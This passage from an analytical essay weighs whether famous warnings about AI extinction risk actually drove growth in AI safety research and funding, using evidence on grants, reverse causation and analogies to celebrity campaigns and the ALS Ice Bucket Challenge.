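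A comparison group is no use if the warnings affected it too. Critics argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. If they were right, the warnings held ethics back, and safety's lead over ethics would overstate how much safety gained. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in an experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* puts the sample at 10,800 people. SciTechDaily reported that participants who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present threats. They still gave bias, misinformation and lost jobs priority over extinction. This is good evidence about public opinion, but less useful for judging how AI researchers pick their topics.

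Grants show a different pattern from papers. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant worth about $110,000 a year. Ford's next grant to the group, in August 2023, was worth about $440,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants were falling. Judging by these donors alone, 2023 was a better year for work on present harms, which the warnings didn't target, than for technical safety. A general rise in concern about AI may well have influenced foundations, even though it can't explain what scientists published.

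A better comparison group would be a subject that chatbots made easier to study but that no famous person had warned about, such as making language models cheaper to run. If papers on that subject also multiplied in 2024, the warnings would explain less of the growth in safety papers.

### Who produced the attention

Reverse causation is a problem for every test based on timing. People from the safety field drafted the 2015 letter, and Open Philanthropy had already funded the Center for AI Safety when the center released the extinction statement. If a donor pays for publicity one year and research the next, attention will rise before research grows even if nobody responds to the publicity, so the order of events isn't enough to establish that one caused the other.

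Some critics suspect the AI companies more than the donors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of catastrophe served to divert attention from the harms the industry was already causing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement.

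Her borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than matching dates, because ChatGPT could have made her worry about AI but wouldn't have led her to that particular sentence. The wording doesn't show what the companies intended. Their chief executives signed the statement, but the pause proposed in the earlier letter would have halted their most valuable work, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests that such warnings are a poor way to distract the public.

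Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as a campaign. Lambert thought Coxon had no idea what he was about to set off. People in the field did add to the reaction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, and Benton, who had recently left, backed Coxon's account. Earlier safety grants may also have contributed to the alarm of 2026 by helping to prepare the audience. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, one of the events that Lambert thought had made people ready to listen.

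### Celebrities, ice buckets and research money

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of an open letter on research funding. The nearest experiment is a vaccination campaign on Twitter in Indonesia, reported in *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019). Because retweets display their origin, the experiment could separate the effect of a celebrity's endorsement from that of audience size. Users were far more likely to like or pass on a message when they could see it came from a celebrity than when a similar message lacked the name. Citing a source in a message made it spread less.

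This fits the open letters fairly well, since most people remember who signed them but few could describe the reasoning. However, Alatas and colleagues measured retweets, which are free and so very different from a donor's decision to fund a laboratory.

The Ice Bucket Challenge moved money much more visibly. In the summer of 2014, as Musk was tweeting about *Superintelligence*, people filmed themselves being drenched in ice water and dared their friends to do the same or donate. They were raising money to fight amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to *Ice bucket challenge bears fruit for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Hrastelj and Robertson, 2016), the challenge raised more than $140 million worldwide. Within about two years, charities that had received some of the money had helped pay for what was then the largest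 genetic study of the disease, which found three new genes linked to it.

Even here, it is hard to tell how much the research grew because of the challenge. *Global research trends in biomarkers, therapeutic targets, and drugs* counts ALS papers on those subjects: 21 in 2005, 114 in 2013, 182 in 2014 and 486 in 2024. It treats 2014 as the start of a period of rapid growth. But scientists must have done most of the work behind the 2014 papers before anyone picked up a bucket, and the verdict on later years depends on the counterfactual:

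- From 2005 to 2013, the yearly total rose by about 12 papers a year. If that had continued, there would have been about 240 papers in 2024. The real figure is twice as high, and the challenge looks like a success.
- Over the same years, the total grew by about 24 percent a year. If that had continued, there would have been about 1,170 papers in 2024. The real figure is less than half of that, and the challenge looks like a failure.

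Both projections use the same eight years of data. The small, fast-growing AI safety field of 2014 would give an equally wide range.

Following the people who received grants is more informative. *The positive impact on translational research* describes a 2020 survey of scientists whose projects AriSLA, an Italian ALS foundation, had funded. Of the 51 who replied, 21 had never worked on ALS before their grant. All 51 were still working on it, and 30 had used their results to win more funding. Scientists who had left the subject were probably less likely to reply, and the survey doesn't measure the effect of the Ice Bucket Challenge. Still, these scientists were asked whether they were new to the subject and whether they had stayed, and nobody has asked all of FLI's 37 teams the same questions.

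ALS research also had advantages that AI safety lacked in 2014. Charities were ready to take the donations, laboratories already studied the disease, and nobody disputed that it was dangerous. People who joined the challenge knew they were supposed to give money, and a very large number did. The signatories of the AI letters appealed to researchers, companies and governments, and did not ask the public for donations. FLI's first round of grants totaled about a twentieth of what the challenge raised, and two donors provided nearly all of the grant money.
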